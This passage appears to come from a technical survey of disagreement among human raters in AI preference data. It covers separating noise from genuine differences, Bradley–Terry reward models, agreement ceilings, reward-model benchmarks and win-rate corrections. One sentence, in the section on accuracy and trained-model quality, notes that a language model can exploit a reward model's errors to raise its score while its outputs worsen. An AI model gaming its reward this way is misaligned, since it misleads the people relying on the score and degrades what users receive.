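
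These shares differ from the rate at which two raters disagree, because a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter. Pairs of InstructGPT's raters agreed 72.6 percent of the time, but groups of five with the same pairwise agreement would be unanimous on only 41 to 49 percent of comparisons.

The researchers developed ten categories of cause from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new comparisons from each dataset and agreed with a kappa of just under 0.6. The table gives the share of diverging comparisons in which each cause appeared. Many comparisons had more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

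| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One output complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
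| Both outputs refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the outputs | 14% | 24% |

Some of the differences between the columns come from the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which invite refusals, and its raters often disagreed about how a model should refuse. This cause of disagreement did not appear in HelpSteer2.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. Their table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They assigned the causes by examining the comparisons, and a difference in length between two outputs does not prove that length decided anyone's choice. Pairs on which raters agree may differ in length just as often. The last row does not measure rater error, because it concerns errors in the outputs, which raters may miss or weigh differently. The table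 also has no row for outputs of nearly equal quality.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method, a statistical model that divides the variation in labels among items, raters and pairs of raters. In its case study, disagreement came mainly from raters' stable tendencies and from consistent patterns in who agreed with whom, which random noise would not produce. This is a single case study, and results may differ for other tasks.

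### Using repeated answers to separate opinion from noise

A more direct way to detect noise is to ask the same person the same question twice. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use such repeats to correct the scores of classifiers. They define a rater's primary label as the answer the rater would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers. Let f be the probability that a rater gives some other answer on a particular occasion. With two options, a rater's answers on two occasions differ when exactly one of them departs from the primary label. The rate of self-disagreement, r, is therefore

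r = 2f(1 − f)

which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

The next step removes this noise from the observed split. If a share p of raters chose an option, and it is the primary label of a share p*, then p = p*(1 − f) + (1 − p*)f. Solving for p* gives

p* = (p − f)/(1 − 2f)

If p is smaller than f, noise alone could explain every vote for that option, so the method sets p* to 0. The researchers then draw labels at random from the corrected split and compare the classifier's prediction with each one, rather than only with the majority label as in the usual test.

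They applied the method to a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which 4 to 10 people judged whether each of 1.8 million online comments was toxic. The dataset contains about 100,000 repeated labels, too few to estimate f for each comment, so they pooled comments with similar splits. Where 55 to 60 percent of raters had chosen a label, people who labeled a comment again changed their answer 29.1 percent of the time, which makes f about 17.6 percent. The correction turns a 60 to 40 split into about 65 to 35, so most of the minority appears to hold a stable opinion.

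A classifier with a popular design from a Jigsaw competition had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against the corrected individual labels. Even a perfect predictor of the majority label had an AUC of only 0.734 against the corrected individual labels, and 0.697 without the noise correction. Noise therefore explains only about an eighth of the drop from 1 to 0.697. The perfect predictor also caught only 49 percent of the cases in which an individual rater's primary label was "toxic", because in the rest most other raters disagreed with that person.

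The perfect predictor's accuracy is the highest any classifier could reach, but its AUC is not, although Gordon and colleagues describe both as upper limits. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of raters who find them toxic could reach an AUC above 0.734, because it would distinguish a 51 percent majority from a unanimous one.

The share of disagreement that comes from noise differs greatly between tasks. The table shows how often the majority label matches individual labels on four other datasets, before and after the correction. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

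| Task | Match before correction | Match after correction | Share of mismatches removed as noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether articles are credible | 49.1% | 62.6% | 27% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% | 2% |
| Choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% | 77% |
| Naming the object in an image | 90.1% | 91.1% | 10% |

Only the adult-content data included repeated labels. For the other three tasks, the researchers estimated f from how well other raters' answers predicted each rater's answers. On the adult-content data, that method would attribute 21 percent of mismatches to noise, compared with 2 percent using the repeated labels, so the figures in the other three rows are rough estimates.

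The researchers also tested the correction on Jigsaw comments that the same person had labeled at least three times, taking that person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction moved accuracy 27 percent of the way toward the value calculated from those primary labels, and AUC 36 percent, so much of the noise remained.

### Repeated preference comparisons

Preference datasets seldom include repeated judgments of the same comparison by the same person, but the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does. Participants compared two replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total. They preferred the same reply 68.0 percent of the time. The figure was 73.9 percent for the 46 comparisons where they had first called one reply much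 better, and 58.6 percent for the 29 where they had called it slightly better. This fits the idea that people are less consistent on close calls, but with so few comparisons the gap could be chance. The 68 percent may also understate consistency, because switching from a slight preference to "about the same" counts as a change.

If we take the 68 percent self-agreement at face value, f is 20 percent. Two raters with identical tastes would then also agree only 68 percent of the time, so 68 percent agreement between raters could occur without any difference in taste.

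Telling noise from stable differences takes both the agreement rate, A, and test-retest consistency, W, for the same raters and comparisons. If f is the same throughout, then

2A − 1 = (2W − 1)(2A* − 1)

where A* is how often two raters' primary labels match. Suppose InstructGPT's raters, who agreed 72.6 percent of the time, would have repeated their own choices 90 percent of the time. A* would be about 78 percent, so noise would account for about 6 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement and stable differences for the other 21 or 22. With a consistency of 80 percent, A* would be about 88 percent and noise would account for more than half.

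Stable differences between raters can come from misunderstandings as well as from taste or values. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently from one day to the next, so researchers can find the misunderstanding by asking raters to explain their choices, but not by repeating questions.

Raters can also be inconsistent without being careless. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of them, the content gave no real basis for a preference. For example, one rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14, a person could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, for example, may seem balanced one day and evasive the next. Only 4 cases suggested confusion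 about the task, and the last involved a political question on which the rater apparently had no settled view. Attention checks would do little to prevent most of these inconsistencies. The researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent, so they show why raters change their answers but not how often.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, the raters who remain no longer represent the original pool. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

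### How the choice of outputs affects agreement

UPHELD shows how agreement varies with the outputs being rated when the raters and instructions stay the same. Five people compared each machine-written reply with the reply a professional writer had given at the same point in a dialogue. They scored similarity of content on a five-point scale and similarity of style on a three-point scale, and judged whether the reply was reasonable. All five gave the same score on about a quarter of items, and the average kappa was 0.33. As checks, Subasic and colleagues also mixed in random replies and rephrased versions of the writer's own reply. Agreement was highest on these checks, where the right score was obvious, and was roughly the same across the language models' replies. The one-quarter figure is not comparable with agreement on a choice between two outputs, because these are ratings on scales.

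The outputs that raters compare also limit which disagreements can appear. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday prompts. Three of the replies were prepared to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and preferences varied widely within every country. The study also gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' replies leaned toward secular values and personal autonomy, which covered only 41 percent of the participants' preferences.

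Developers usually collect preferences on outputs sampled from such models. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four sampled replies included a traditional one. A rater who wanted a religious answer to a prompt about grief would usually have to choose among secular ones, based on qualities such as length or tone, so high agreement on these outputs would not show that the raters share values.

When the researchers asked a model for four replies representing diverse values, the share of sets that included a traditional reply rose to 60 percent. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters. At least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which is enough to see how raters split on a single prompt. Raters who seemed to agree on ordinary outputs might well disagree on these more varied replies.

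Better models can also lower agreement, because raters are then comparing two good outputs. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, raters agree less often about the work of stronger models.

### Agreement rates across studies

The table below lists agreement rates from several preference datasets. The 2022 figure comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) and is for Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies, judged on helpfulness or harmlessness. For the same study, 50 people recruited through the website Prolific also judged comparisons from that dataset. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) concerns AI agents that handle private information, *SocialArena* (2026) tests the social intelligence of language models, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compares research ideas written by AI systems.

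| Data | Who was compared | Treatment of ties | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chatbot replies (2022) | Researchers with crowdworkers | Not stated | 63% |
| Anthropic's chatbot replies, judged again (2026) | Prolific participants with the original labels | Raters had to choose | 56.1% |
| *PrivacyAlign* (2026) | Raters with each other | Not stated | 78.1% |
| *SocialArena* (2026) | Three raters with each other | Four possible answers, counted separately | 56.7% |
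| *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) | Raters with each other | A tie is a third answer | 44.0% |

The *SocialArena* rate can be calculated from the published pattern of answers. All three raters agreed on 39.18 percent of items, and only two of the three agreed on another 52.54 percent. When only two agree, one of the three possible pairs of raters matches, so the rate of agreement between pairs is 39.18 + 52.54/3, or about 56.7 percent.

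The first two rows show how agreement can change with the pool of raters. Both compare people with the crowdworkers who labeled Anthropic's data, and Anthropic's own researchers matched those labels more often than the Prolific participants did. The two groups may also have seen different comparisons. Neither figure measures how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other, because the data have only one rater per prompt. Some of the Prolific participants' choices were also weakly held. When the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen and rejected outputs, some participants justified the one they had rejected.

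The figure in the last row is low in large part because of how ties are counted. Two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44 percent of the time and chose opposite sides only 10 percent of the time. In the other 46 percent, one called a tie and the other did not. Giving those cases half credit would raise the rate to 67 percent. Dropping every comparison that either person called a tie could raise it to as high as 81 percent (44/54), which would move this dataset from the bottom of the table to the top.

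The number of possible answers also affects how often raters agree by chance. Raters in *SocialArena* had four answers, and if they used all four equally often, chance agreement would be 25 percent. Kappa would then be about 0.42, close to the 0.45 for InstructGPT's raters, although the raw agreement rates differ by 16 percentage points. If the raters used some answers more than others, kappa would be lower.

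*PrivacyAlign* has the highest agreement rate, 78.1 percent, with a kappa of 0.606. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 44 percent. Chance agreement cannot fall below 50 percent when raters from one pool choose between only two answers, so these raters probably had a third, such as a tie. That makes 78.1 percent more impressive than the same rate on a forced choice between two answers. The raters may have agreed more often because they were looking for something specific, since they also marked whether each response leaked private information or left out something needed. But specific questions do not guarantee a high kappa. The raters agreed about omissions 75.8 percent of the time, yet kappa was only 0.12 because they marked few responses as omitting anything.

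Combining figures from different studies can give impossible results. If raters' answers are independent, the members of a pool must on average agree with themselves at least as often as with each other on the same comparisons. Yet the 68 percent self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is lower than the 72.6 percent agreement between InstructGPT's raters. With both figures, the formula for A* gives a 113 percent match rate between the primary labels of two InstructGPT raters. An agreement rate is specific to its pool of raters, task and set of outputs, so researchers who want a ceiling for their own data have to measure agreement on that data.

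## What reward-model accuracy means when raters disagree

For InstructGPT, OpenAI published both an agreement rate and a reward model's accuracy from the same team of raters. Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4 ± 0.4 percent of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6 ± 0.9 percent of the time.

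The drop of 2.8 points is small, so most of what the models learned was common to the whole team. But every group had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well the models would predict other people's choices.

Both scores are hard to interpret without the ceiling, the highest accuracy a model could reach given how much the raters disagree. For these raters, it lies between 72.6 and 83.6 percent, so a reward model at 72.4 percent could improve by anywhere from 0.2 to 11.2 points. The table shows how to interpret both scores under the two patterns of disagreement that give the ends of that range.

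| | All-or-nothing pattern | Uniform pattern |
|---|---|---|
| How raters split | Unanimous on 45% of comparisons, coin tosses on 55% | 84 to 16 on every comparison |
| Agreement ceiling | 72.6% | 83.6% |
| Majority label found, own raters (72.4% accuracy) | 99.6% | 83% |
| Majority label found, left-out raters (69.6% accuracy) | 93% | 79% |

The last two rows count only comparisons that have a majority. In the uniform pattern, a model that finds the majority label with probability t matches a random rater with probability 0.836t + 0.164(1 − t), which equals 0.724 when t is about 0.83. In the all-or-nothing pattern, the coin tosses contribute 27.4 points whatever the model does, so a model reaches 72.4 percent only if it is right on practically every unanimous comparison. An accuracy of 72.4 percent could thus belong to a nearly perfect model or to one that misses the majority preference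 on one comparison in six.

### Learning the majority preference from single labels

OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so in the uniform pattern about one label in six records the minority's choice. A reward model can still learn what the majority prefers. It scores every output with the same parameters, so it effectively pools the labels of similar comparisons, and the majority's choices tend to outweigh the minority's.

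The number of labels needed to learn the majority preference depends on how evenly raters split. Suppose a model treats a set of comparisons as identical and learns whichever choice is more common. If raters split 80 to 20, nine labels are enough to find the majority preference 98 percent of the time. If they split 60 to 40, reaching the same success rate takes about 100 labels.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested reward learning with deliberately noisy labels. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6 percent differed from their clean versions, so even a perfect predictor of the clean labels would have matched only 66.4 percent of the noisy ones. Learning followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only with more comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites a similar theoretical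 result by Im and Li (2025) that moderate noise doesn't necessarily prevent learning if the data are well structured.

Collecting more labels does not help when most raters make the same mistake, because the model only learns the mistake more firmly. A few prolific raters can also supply most of the labels. The model then learns the preferences expressed in most labels, which may not be those of most raters.

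A reward model may also lack information that the raters had. A rater who runs two programs will probably prefer the one that works, but a model that only reads the code cannot always tell which one works. Such comparisons look alike to the model but have opposite majority labels, so pooling them does not help it predict the majority choice. On rare kinds of prompts, the training data may contain too few similar comparisons for the majority choices to outweigh the minority ones, or the model may memorize the minority choices.

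### The Bradley–Terry model

InstructGPT's formula for turning a score difference d into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Most other reward models use it too. The difference between two players' chess ratings predicts who will win in the same way.

During training, the loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

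loss = ln(1 + e^(r_l − r_w))

where r_w is the score of the chosen output and r_l the score of the rejected one. If a share p of raters prefers the first output, the average loss is lowest when

d = ln(p/(1 − p))

A 50 to 50 split among raters gives a score difference of 0, a 60 to 40 split about 0.4, and an 84 to 16 split about 1.7. Training with this loss therefore scores two responses as close in quality when raters disagree about which is better.

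That makes sense when raters share a standard and differ only on close calls, but less so when they want different things. If half of raters firmly prefer a 356-word answer about necklaces and the other half a 53-word one, the two answers get equal scores, just as two nearly identical answers would. The loss also leaves out how much each rater cares. If 60 percent slightly prefer one output and 40 percent find it offensive, that output still gets the higher score. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that training on such mixed preferences amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. The winner is not always the option with the greatest average benefit.

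Careless mistakes also cause disagreement that doesn't depend on the difference in quality. Under the formula, disagreement vanishes as that difference grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early study in which people compared short clips of an AI system's behavior, therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time. The probability of choosing the first clip becomes 0.9/(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95 percent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the earlier study did not explain why it chose 10 percent, and estimates the rate from data instead.

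Without such a correction, the scores cannot fit all the data at once. Suppose output A is truly 3 points better than B, and B is 3 points better than C. If 10 percent of answers are random, raters prefer A to B about 91 percent of the time, and B to C equally often. The uncorrected formula estimates each difference at about 2.3 points and predicts that raters will prefer A to C 99 percent of the time, but they do so 95 percent of the time. To fit the data as well as possible, the scores have to shrink large differences in quality, stretch small ones, or both. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT has no correction for random answers.

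### Benchmarks with constructed or verified answers

Some benchmarks avoid most disagreement by choosing comparisons with a defensible right answer. *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, includes pairs in which one answer has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. Its successor has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent rather than 50. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe a different check for each type of prompt:

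- For factual questions, two language models had to agree independently on whether an answer was accurate.
- For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checked whether the answer complied.
- For math, the researchers took a majority vote among model answers and then checked every item by hand.
- For safety, they used written rubrics and human checks, and were cautious where users might disagree about what a model should do.
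- For general requests, they altered the prompt to produce off-topic answers, and checked this method rather than every item.

Another part of the benchmark, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

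The highest accuracy a reward model can reach on such a benchmark depends on how many labels are wrong, not on how often raters agree. If the checks worked, that limit is close to 100 percent. In the 2025 results, the top reward model averaged 84.1 percent but scored only 66.3 percent on precise instructions. A program determined which of those answers were correct, so the model's misses there are errors rather than differences in taste. To get labels this clear, the benchmark leaves out many of the comparisons people disagree about.

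Scores on the two kinds of test can differ greatly. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for many models on RewardBench 2 and on PPE, a benchmark that includes people's votes between chatbot answers. The table shows some of these results.

| Model | RewardBench 2 (guessing: about 25%) | Human votes in PPE (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 70.6% |
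| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7% | 64.2% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 67.7% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 53.4% | 62.1% |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B was right on about three quarters of the benchmark but was only slightly better than chance at predicting votes. The best score on the votes among the models in the table is 70.6 percent. Judging whether that is close to the highest score possible would require an agreement rate for the same voters.

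*JudgeProfile* (2026) reports the accuracy of five newer language models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on WebGPT, a set of human choices between answers to questions. All five scored between 69.0 and 70.4 percent. Scores this close may reflect a ceiling set by rater disagreement, or a weakness the models share. On MT-Human, another human-labeled dataset in the study, the same models scored between 62.6 and 72.8 percent, but reweighting them, a way of steering their preferences, brought all five to about 80 or 81 percent. On WebGPT, reweighting changed no score by more than 1.2 points. This makes a ceiling more likely there but does not prove that one exists.

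### Measures that use the split

Developers can learn more by reporting accuracy separately for each size of split, as *TASTE* recommends for its graphic-design data. In InstructGPT's case, this would separate the two explanations of the 72.4 percent score. With four labels per comparison, the model would match the panel's majority at these rates:

| Split among four raters | All-or-nothing pattern | Uniform pattern |
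|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 93% | 83% |
| 3–1 | 50% | 81% |

If the reward model's accuracy drops sharply on comparisons where raters split 3–1, the majority choice in those comparisons may be essentially random. If accuracy stays at 81 percent, those comparisons contain a real majority preference, and the model can still improve on the 4–0 splits it gets wrong.

*TASTE* also sets an upper bound by assuming that a model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 split right and guesses on every 3–2 split. This bound is lower than it needs to be, because five raters from a pool that divides 70 to 30 often split 3–2, and a good model could still predict which side most of the pool would take.

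Accuracy also doesn't reflect a model's confidence. When raters split 60 to 40 on a comparison, a model that gives the majority's choice a probability of 60 percent and one that gives it 99 percent are equally accurate. Log loss and the Brier score distinguish them. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to a rater's choice, and it averages 0.67 for the first model and 1.85 for the second. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the choice, coded as 1 or 0, and it averages 0.24 for the first and 0.39 for the second. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that a model does best on either measure by reporting the true split of the rater pool.

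The Brier score has a further advantage. If a share p of raters prefers the first output and the model predicts q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is unavoidable, and its average is half the rate at which two raters disagree. The lowest possible Brier score is therefore (1 − A)/2, where A is the agreement rate. For InstructGPT's raters it is 0.137, whatever the pattern of disagreement, while a model that always predicts 50 percent scores 0.25. The agreement rate gives only a range for the best accuracy and the best log loss, which for these raters could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.45. A model's Brier score exceeds the minimum by the average squared gap between its probabilities and the true splits.

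Comparing predictions with the vote shares of a few raters is less reliable. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study in which five people rated each comment for cyberbullying, points out that even a model that predicted the whole pool's split perfectly could not match five sampled votes exactly. If a pool divides evenly between two options, the share among five raters will differ from 50 percent by 19 points on average.

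The same study found that calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often people choose each label, recovered most of the distribution of votes without retraining. The models' main error had been overconfidence. A simple way to calibrate a Bradley–Terry reward model is to divide every score difference by the same positive number. This can improve the Brier score without changing the accuracy, because the same output in each pair still has the higher score.

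Such rescaling cannot help a model that cannot distinguish contested comparisons from clear ones. Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that standard reward models often score one output much higher than the other even when raters are divided. They argue that a model should give such outputs equal or nearly equal scores.

Wang and colleagues built a reward model that produces a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. The scores fell into separate clusters for 63.2 percent of outputs that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 37.6 percent of those on which raters nearly agreed. Separate clusters are therefore only a partial guide to disagreement between raters. The model's uncertainty was still useful. On another benchmark, its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rose from 80.8 to 88.1 percent when the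 researchers excluded the 30 percent about which it was least certain.

### Accuracy and the quality of the trained model

How much a reward model's accuracy matters depends on how developers use the model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers on seven other tests.

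The link was much weaker for the 17 reward models used in reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 percent produced similarly good language models. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains one reason. Reinforcement learning moves a language model toward outputs that score better than its others. If the outputs it usually produces all get nearly the same score, it learns very slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. To test this, the researchers used an existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences and made a version that ranked every pair of outputs the same way but gave them more similar scores. A language model trained with this perfectly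 accurate version improved more slowly than with reward models that correctly ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the language model's own outputs.

After one pass through the training prompts, improvement correlated at 0.83 with how widely the scores varied and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment deliberately included a reward model that was perfectly accurate but produced slow improvement. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors and raise its score while its outputs get worse.

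*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors also differ in their effects. Wrongly scoring an output that the language model almost never produces does little harm. Giving too low a score to a mediocre output can even help, because the language model might otherwise settle on it and take a long time to find a better one. Ordinary accuracy counts all of these errors equally.

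Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the language models improved. They also tried a version of accuracy that excludes errors unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted improvement better, but no version had a correlation with improvement above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Like Razin and colleagues, they mainly measured improvement with another reward model, and they found similar trends when they used a GPT model to evaluate the outputs instead. Neither the reward model nor the GPT model measures how a divided pool of people would judge the trained models.

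## What win rates mean when raters disagree

The most direct way to find out what people think of a trained model is to have them compare its outputs with another model's. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3 percent of comparisons. GPT-3 follows instructions better when its prompt begins with a few examples, and InstructGPT won 71 ± 4 percent of comparisons against this few-shot version. The study also compared models with a fixed baseline, a GPT-3 trained only on answers written by the contractors. InstructGPT won 73.4 percent of these comparisons, while versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, won 29.8 and 26.8 percent respectively.

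A win rate is an average over both prompts and people, so a rate of 71 percent could mean that most people slightly favor the new model on every prompt, or that everyone prefers it on some prompts and dislikes it on others. The agreement rate on the same comparisons helps distinguish these cases.

### How a win rate and an agreement rate limit each other

Let p be the share of the rater pool that prefers the new system's output in one comparison. The win rate, W, is the average of p. (W stands for the win rate from here on, not for test-retest consistency.) Averaging the probability that two random raters agree, p² + (1 − p)², over all comparisons gives

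A = W² + (1 − W)² + 2V

where V is the variance of p, a measure of how much the split changes from one comparison to the next. A variance is never negative, so

A ≥ W² + (1 − W)²

and therefore

W ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

The win rate, W, can't exceed the agreement ceiling, C. A predictor that always chooses the new system's output matches a random rater with probability W, and no predictor can do better than C.

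InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate over GPT-3 requires raters to agree on at least 74.5 percent of those comparisons (0.85² + 0.15²), which is more than the 72.6 percent agreement among training raters across the whole study. Raters probably agreed more often when one output came from plain GPT-3, the weakest model they judged. Sampling error could also explain the gap, since a win rate of 82 percent, the bottom of the confidence interval, requires only 70.5 percent agreement. The 71 percent win rate over few-shot GPT-3 requires only 58.8 percent agreement.

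### Different situations behind a 71 percent win rate

The table shows four patterns that all produce a win rate of 71 percent. The last column gives the agreement ceiling, which is the share of raters' choices a developer would match by using whichever system most raters prefer on each prompt.

| Pattern | Agreement rate | Best choice on each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison splits 71 to 29 | 58.8% | 71% |
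| Unanimous wins on 71% of comparisons, unanimous losses on 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Unanimous wins on 43.6%, unanimous losses on 1.6%, even splits on 54.8% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Half split 97 to 3 for the new system, half split 45 to 55 against it | 72.6% | 76% |

If every comparison splits 71 to 29 in favor of the new system, about three in ten people prefer the old system's answer on each prompt. They may be the same people each time, such as those who like short answers, in which case the new system is worse for them on every prompt. Or everyone may sometimes be in the minority. The win rate and the agreement rate would be the same in either case, so the developer would have to follow individual raters across many comparisons to tell which is true.

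When wins and losses are unanimous, the new system is better for all users on some prompts and worse for all of them on the rest. The developer can look for what the lost prompts have in common, then satisfy everyone by fixing the new system or sending those prompts to the old one. This approach would achieve nothing if every comparison split 71 to 29, because most people would prefer the new system on every prompt.

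The last two patterns match the study's general agreement rate, but nobody knows whether that rate applies to the few-shot comparisons. Even if it does, the new system could be losing the majority vote on about 2 percent of prompts or on half of them.

These conclusions also depend on users resembling the raters. InstructGPT's raters judged answers to other people's prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The win rates are therefore weak evidence about the prompts most likely to cause disagreement.

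### Correcting a win rate for rater error

Some of the votes for few-shot GPT-3 may have been mistakes. Random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50 percent, so the true figure would be higher than 71 percent. To estimate it, suppose that every comparison has a better output and that each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability e. The new system wins a vote if its output is better and the rater is right, or if its output is worse and the rater is wrong:

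W_observed = W_true(1 − e) + (1 − W_true)e

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

W_observed − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(W_true − 1/2)

Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so A = (1 − e)² + e², which means that 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)². Substituting this into the line above gives the correction:

W_true = 1/2 + (W_observed − 1/2)/√(2A − 1)

If raters agree 72.6 percent of the time, e is about 16 percent and the square root is 0.672. An observed win rate of 71 percent then corrects to about 81 percent, and one of 85 percent corrects to 102 percent, which is impossible.

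The formula gives more than 100 percent exactly when W is above (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. This cannot happen if W and A are exact figures for the same raters and comparisons, whatever causes the disagreement. Unless sampling error explains the impossible result, it shows that the general agreement rate does not fit the GPT-3 comparisons. It does not show whether the disagreement came from mistakes. With the held-out raters' agreement rate of 77.3 percent, the formula gives 97 percent, which is possible.

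The 81 percent figure uses the same borrowed agreement rate, so it may be wrong even though it is a possible win rate. The corrected win rate would stay at 71 percent if raters agreed on every few-shot comparison, and would rise to 100 percent if they agreed on only 58.8 percent of them.

The correction also assumes that raters are equally likely to make a mistake on every comparison. Suppose they are always right on 45.2 percent of comparisons and guess on the rest, and that the new system is better equally often in both groups of comparisons. Agreement is again 72.6 percent, but we have to divide the observed lead by 0.452 instead of 0.672, which corrects a 71 percent win rate to about 96 percent.

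The win rate needs no correction if raters disagree because their preferences really differ. If 29 percent of careful raters prefer the old system's output, a person from the pool will prefer the new system's output 71 percent of the time. Raising that figure to 81 percent would count the minority's preferences as mistakes. The 81 percent could still be a valid answer to a different question. If every comparison split 84 to 16 one way or the other, it would be the share of comparisons in which most raters preferred the new system.

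If the disagreement is partly noise and partly genuine, replacing the agreement rate in the formula with test-retest consistency corrects only for the noise. If raters repeat their own choices 90 percent of the time, the square root becomes √0.8, or 0.894, and the 71 percent win rate rises to about 73.5 percent. If they repeat them 80 percent of the time, the win rate rises to about 77 percent. OpenAI would have needed the same raters to repeat some of the few-shot comparisons to know which adjustment to make.

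### Rater error and the number of comparisons needed

Even if nobody corrects the win rate, rater error makes a real difference between systems harder to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard approximation for the number of votes needed, leaving out ties:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50 percent. With that many votes, a study has a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Halving the difference quadruples the number of votes.

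Rater error multiplies δ, the win rate's distance from 50 percent, by √(2A − 1), where A is the rate at which raters agree. The number of votes needed to detect a preference is proportional to 1/δ², so rater error multiplies it by 1/(2A − 1). That factor is about 2.2 at 72.6 percent agreement and would be 5 at 60 percent.

| True win rate | Votes needed without error | Observed win rate with error | Votes needed with error |
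|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 260 | 56.7% | 580 |
| 55% | 1,050 | 53.4% | 2,330 |
| 52% | 6,600 | 51.3% | 14,500 |

Genuine disagreement between raters does not increase the number of votes needed to detect a given win rate. If each comparison gets one vote from a new rater, a 55 percent win rate takes about 1,050 votes to detect, whether raters would split 55 to 45 on every comparison or agree unanimously on each one. The pattern of disagreement matters only when several people judge the same comparison, where it affects how best to divide a budget between raters and prompts.

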